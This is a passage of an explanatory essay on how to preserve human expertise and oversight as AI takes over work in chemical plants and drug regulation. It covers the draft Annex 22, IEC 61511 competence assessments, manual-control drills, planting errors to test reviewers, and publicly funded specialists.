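Much of the AI in industrial chemistry may never count as high-risk. Under the amended law, software that only optimises performance has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The supplier of a controller like the one at Yokkaichi could argue that a failure would not endanger anyone, because separate equipment would shut the column down. The European Commission uses similar reasoning about AI that optimises an electricity grid on its *Critical Infrastructure* page.

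That page covers the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not the manufacture of chemicals. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network would be high-risk, but an AI that runs the factory making the water's disinfectant would not be on the list, even if the waterworks could not operate without that factory. The Act also exempts AI built and used only for scientific research, which may cover much of antibody design.

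### A stricter draft for medicines factories

The EU's draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing come closer to requiring proof of competence. European regulators wrote them with PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates. The draft *Annex 22* says manufacturers should not use generative AI, including language models, where it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data reliability. In those uses, a model should stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input.

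A manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it should then monitor that person's training and consistency, as for any other manual process. This requirement does not apply if the model has passed full testing, so the person's skill could fade without anyone measuring it.

The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To show this, a company has to measure how well people do the job before the AI takes over. It could test the same people again five years later to see how much skill they have lost, although the draft doesn't require this.

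*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, an article by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a case that shows how hard such monitoring can be. A drug company used AI to rate the risk of problems in its factories. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that the AI had never rated a problem at one packaging site as high-risk. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it gave low ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing. Even a skilled reviewer had little chance of noticing this by checking one rating at a time.

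Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026. The consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had said it expected a final text by the end of the year. The final version may not keep the draft's limit on generative AI. For a workshop that began on 30 June, the agency asked experts how the rules could accommodate such models, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of technical safeguards and human oversight would be enough (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*, 2026). The annex will cover only manufacturing, so it will not protect the skills of people who design drugs or review trials.

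### Separate shutdown systems

Chemical companies around the world follow IEC 61511, the main standard for safety instrumented systems. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) describes these systems as an autonomous way to reduce risk. A company that gives an AI control of a column therefore still needs a safety instrumented system.

The standard also goes further than the AI Act on competence. According to Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, companies must have a procedure for managing the competence of everyone who works on the safety system. They must assess these people periodically and whenever someone changes role, and keep records of the results. But exida's *Are you undertaking periodic personnel performance assessments* points out that the standard does not specify the frequency or method of these assessments, so a short written quiz every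 five years might be enough.

Inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) use separate HSE guidance to judge how a company manages competence. But for the operation and maintenance of safety systems, HSE's *Discipline guidance* accepts documents showing that the company follows the standard. Good documents are useful evidence, but they don't prove that an engineer could still spot a badly chosen pressure limit.

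The assessments also concern the safety system, so an operator could pass one without being able to run the column by hand. IEC's February set of standards (IEC, 2026) still contains the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, with a 2017 amendment. The 61508 Association expects a new edition of the parent standard, IEC 61508, in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). A later revision of IEC 61511 could extend the assessments to operators who supervise AI.

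The US Chemical Safety Board investigates serious chemical accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot fine companies, write regulations or require anyone to prove competence. It matters here because it employs people who can work out why a plant failed and who are not paid by the plant's owner. In 2025, the White House proposed ending the board's funding and closing it by the end of September 2026. Other agencies also investigate chemical accidents, but they mainly look for broken rules, and an accident caused by lost expertise may not involve a broken rule.

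### Practising by hand

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that the law should require overseers to show they can override an AI, and that employers should have them practise regularly without it. It compares overseers to pilots, who it says must regularly fly without the autopilot. American rules are less strict. Airlines must train pilots in a simulator to fly manually in certain situations, including slow flight and unreliable airspeed readings. The Federal Aviation Administration also encourages pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, but sets no minimum.

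Recent practice seems to matter. In a study published in 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots make a manual approach in a simulator. The pilots' recent practice at flying by hand predicted their performance better than their total experience did. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. The researchers did not assign pilots to routes at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

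A chemical plant could have operators run an AI-controlled unit by hand for one 12-hour shift a month. At Yokkaichi, the AI reportedly used 40% less steam than manual control to hold the column's level, so these shifts would raise the year's steam use for that purpose by about 1%. But if five crews took turns, each would get only two or three practice shifts a year, and most would be uneventful. The pilots in the 2014 simulator experiment had kept their manual skills and struggled mainly to work out what was wrong, so operators also need to practise diagnosing faults.

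### Refresher training

A simulator can include faults that would be too dangerous to create in a real plant. Annette Kluge, Barbara Frank and colleagues studied refresher training with a simulated plant that separates wastewater into clean water and a solvent. Volunteers learned to start up the plant and did it again weeks later. In between, some had a refresher, such as repeating the procedure or rehearsing its steps mentally. These groups generally kept more of the skill than those without one.

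These experiments are good evidence that a short refresher can slow forgetting. But the volunteers were beginners, the gaps lasted weeks instead of years, and the procedure had a fixed sequence of steps. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault has no such sequence to remember, so refreshers may preserve emergency procedures better than they preserve judgement.

If a plant gives each of its 20 operators three days of simulator training a year, the training takes 60 working days, or about a quarter of one person's working year. The plant also has to pay for instructors and the simulator. A plant that trains its AI controller on a simulation, as Yokogawa did, already has part of what it needs to train operators. However, operators who train on the same simulation as the AI will not learn about hazards that the simulation leaves out.

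### Planting errors for reviewers to find

People who review documents need a different kind of practice. An employer can put deliberate errors into hazard studies or drug applications and record how many the reviewers catch. Airport security already does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, shows the screener afterwards which ones were fake, and keeps a score.

Planting errors in the AI's work may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A reviewer who checks a very reliable AI is also looking for something rare. Planting errors makes them more common, but reviewers who expect errors will probably raise more false alarms too.

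Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones get through:

estimated real errors = real errors found / share of planted errors found

If reviewers find 24 of 30 planted errors (80%) and 40 real ones, the estimated total is 50 real errors, of which they missed ten. With only 30 planted errors, the reviewers' true catch rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, so the number they missed is very uncertain. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones.

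The test should match what the AI might get wrong. An agency could check whether a drug reviewer relies too much on AI summaries by removing one important case from a summary of side-effect reports and seeing whether the reviewer notices. A company testing for the problem Bhandari described would have to plant a pattern across many records. Experts need to design both tests, and someone has to keep a list of the planted errors so that none ends up in a real decision.

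Reviewers also need enough time to check the AI's work. Branda and Ciccozzi argue in *The comfort of automation* that human supervision in the life sciences takes time, incentives and infrastructure as well as skill. If a reviewer catches most planted errors in an unhurried test but few on a normal day, the employer should reduce the reviewer's workload before providing more training.

### Work for trainees and pay for specialists

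Planted errors can reveal that expertise is shrinking, but they do not train new experts. A company could do that by reserving some work for trainees. A junior chemist might write every fifth hazard study without AI, then compare it with the AI's version and discuss the differences with a senior colleague. The company would still have the AI's study, so the plant would be no less safe.

Some indirect evidence supports this approach. The Japanese colonoscopy study found no decline among doctors who did about half of their work without AI. But those doctors were already trained, and no study has followed trainees in chemistry or immunology who had work reserved for them. One in five hazard studies may be too few, or more than trainees need.

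The main difficulty is cost. In the earlier example, the company expected to lose $50,000 by training a junior chemist whose work AI could do for almost nothing. A grant slightly larger than that loss would make the training worthwhile. An industry could pay for such grants with a levy on all its companies, including those that only hire people other companies have trained. Britain already has a training levy in engineering construction, the industry that builds and maintains chemical plants and other large industrial sites.

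Some specialists may have no commercial employer. The US nuclear weapons programme faced this problem after the country stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. Since then, the government has paid scientists to judge the condition of its warheads by means such as computer simulations, laboratory experiments and taking sample warheads apart. The heads of the weapons laboratories report on the stockpile every year. Los Alamos and Livermore, which have both designed warheads, review each other's work. In 2015, Congress created a programme to exercise design skills and pass them on to younger staff.

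This *stockpile stewardship* shows that a government can keep a rare profession going for more than 30 years after its main activity stopped. It is also expensive. The wider nuclear weapons budget, which includes making and refurbishing weapons, was about $19 billion in 2024. The programme still lost the ability to make Fogbank, and without test explosions, nobody can fully check whether the specialists' judgements are right.

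Specialists in drug and chemical safety would cost far less, because they need laboratories and time rather than weapons factories. Suppose a government wants 20 experts in how human immune systems respond to new antibodies. If training takes ten years and careers last another 30, it needs two new experts every three years and about seven trainees at any time. At $300,000 each, these 27 people would cost about $8 million a year. Ten such groups would cost about $81 million a year, slightly more than 1% of the FDA's budget of roughly $7 billion.

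Public employment would also reduce conflicts of interest like those in the heparin investigation. But specialists who never see a real factory or application could lose touch with the work, so they would need to regularly take part in inspections and reviews.

### Seventy-two hours without AI

A 2026 proposal would combine several of these methods into one test for chemical plants. A plant would have to show that its staff could run it safely for 72 hours with the AI switched off. No regulator has adopted the proposal, but it is much more precise than a general promise of human oversight.

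A plant would first define the conditions under which staff would switch the AI off or restrict it to giving advice. These include missing or corrupted sensor data, unstable control, readings approaching the limits at which the plant shuts down, a suspected cyberattack, and advice from the AI that conflicts with what operators see for themselves.

The operator at the controls could turn the AI off immediately, without asking the team that manages it. A shift supervisor would decide how long to leave it off. Security staff would investigate a suspected attack but could not overrule an urgent safety decision. With this authority, the operators at Yokkaichi would probably have stopped the AI unnecessarily during its trial. Some unnecessary stops are acceptable if they keep operators from hesitating, provided that stopping the AI is itself safe.

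The plant would also set a time limit for reaching stable manual control, such as 30 minutes, and run drills to measure whether staff could meet it. Automatic shutdown equipment works within seconds, but people may need much longer to work out the state of the plant. During a drill, staff would keep their ordinary control screens, alarms and written procedures but lose the AI's recommendations, forecasts and alarm sorting. The plant would record how long they took, how many errors they made and what share of the staff had ever taken part.

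Even after the AI worked again, people would keep running the unit while engineers found the cause of the problem and checked the data and the model. The AI would then make recommendations for a while, without controlling the unit, so that managers could compare them with the operators' decisions.

The proposal illustrates all this with a hypothetical distillation column that AI has helped to run for three years. The AI begins to recommend more aggressive operation, the column becomes unstable and the staff switch the AI off. They expect to regain control in 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes much longer. One junior operator realises they have never run the column without the AI. Because the example is invented, it is not evidence of how long a real recovery would take or how many operators have never worked without AI.

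The closest real cases involve ordinary computers. In March 2019, a cyberattack disabled much of the computer network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company kept many of its plants running by switching to manual work, and retired employees who remembered the older procedures came back to help. It still lost tens of millions of dollars. If a similar attack hit a company 20 years after it adopted AI, there might be no retirees who remembered how to do the work without it.

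By the rule of three, passing the test with no serious problems in 72 hours is still consistent with an average of up to one a day. The test therefore has to include faults, and the dangerous ones should be simulated. A three-day test also doesn't show that a plant has enough staff for a longer outage. If a unit needs two operators at a time, four people on 12-hour shifts can cover the whole test, but running the unit indefinitely on a 42-hour week takes eight, before allowing for illness and holidays. A plant that might lose its AI for months should have to show that it has all eight.

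### Whether the drills are worth it

Drills can cause the accidents they are supposed to prevent. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a safety test for which operators had disabled some of the reactor's protective systems. Chemical plants are especially vulnerable when staff start them up, shut them down or change how they run, and the pipe at Flixborough burst during a restart.

The risk added by a manual drill depends mostly on how much worse people are than the AI at running the plant. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year under AI control, and that manual control is three times as dangerous. A 72-hour drill takes up 0.8% of the year, so it raises the annual risk by about 1.6%, which adds roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of a serious accident. If the AI fails unexpectedly once every ten years, the drill is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance that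 such a failure leads to a serious accident by at least 1 in 6,000.

These numbers are invented, and the result changes if the operators have already lost their skills. If that makes manual control 50 times as dangerous, the same drill raises the annual risk by about 40%. A plant that has relied on AI for years without a break should start its drills in a simulator, then try one unit for a few hours with experienced staff present. The shutdown system should stay on throughout.

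A related objection is that it may be wrong to give people work that an AI does better. The objection is strong in medicine, where a patient could be harmed because a doctor needed practice. In many cases, though, people can practise without making the final decision. A drug reviewer can write down their own concerns about an application before opening the AI's summary, and then use both. This takes longer, but the application gets two partly independent checks.

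Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. But people liked these versions least, so reviewers might abandon the habit unless their employer required it.

Preserving every skill would be too expensive. The skills worth funding are those people need to catch serious errors when there is no cheap test and the harm appears late, or to take over from the AI within minutes.

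### A minimum for each field

No experiment has established how much expertise people need to keep. But the accidents and the evidence on lost skills suggest they need at least enough to notice the most dangerous errors and act on them.

Industrial chemistry would need to keep:

- Operators who have recently practised running each hazardous unit without AI, or shutting it down if manual operation is not practical. They may have only minutes to act, which is too little time to relearn a skill.
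- A shutdown system that the AI cannot change, and engineers who can choose its limits and test it. It can protect the plant when both the AI and the operators are wrong.
- Several engineers for each type of hazardous process who still write some safety studies themselves, including at least one who works outside the company. A hazard that a study misses may stay hidden until an accident.
- Laboratory samples that people choose and test without the AI, because a plant may use similar models to control a process and to estimate the quality of its product.
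- Enough stock, or another source of supply, to cover the time that a restart without AI has taken in a realistic test. This matters most for products such as water-treatment chemicals, which people cannot go without for long.

Immunology would need to keep:

- Scientists who can invent a new assay as well as run an existing one. The heparin investigation depended on such people.
- Specialists who understand how immune responses differ between people, animals and laboratory models. They are the people most likely to notice when a safety test could mislead, as the animal tests of TGN1412 did.
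- Reviewers who regularly read complete applications and original side-effect reports, and whose employers measure how many planted errors they catch. A summary gives no sign of what it leaves out.
- Clinical trials and long-term monitoring that record which batch each patient received. They can reveal harm that neither people nor AI predicted, and help investigators trace it to its source.
- People in more than one organisation who know how to make each essential vaccine, along with stored samples of older batches. If a manufacturer changes its process, they can compare the new product with one that is known to work.

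Both fields would also need to keep recruiting trainees who do some of this work themselves, because a gap in recruitment can take ten years to show up as a shortage of experts.
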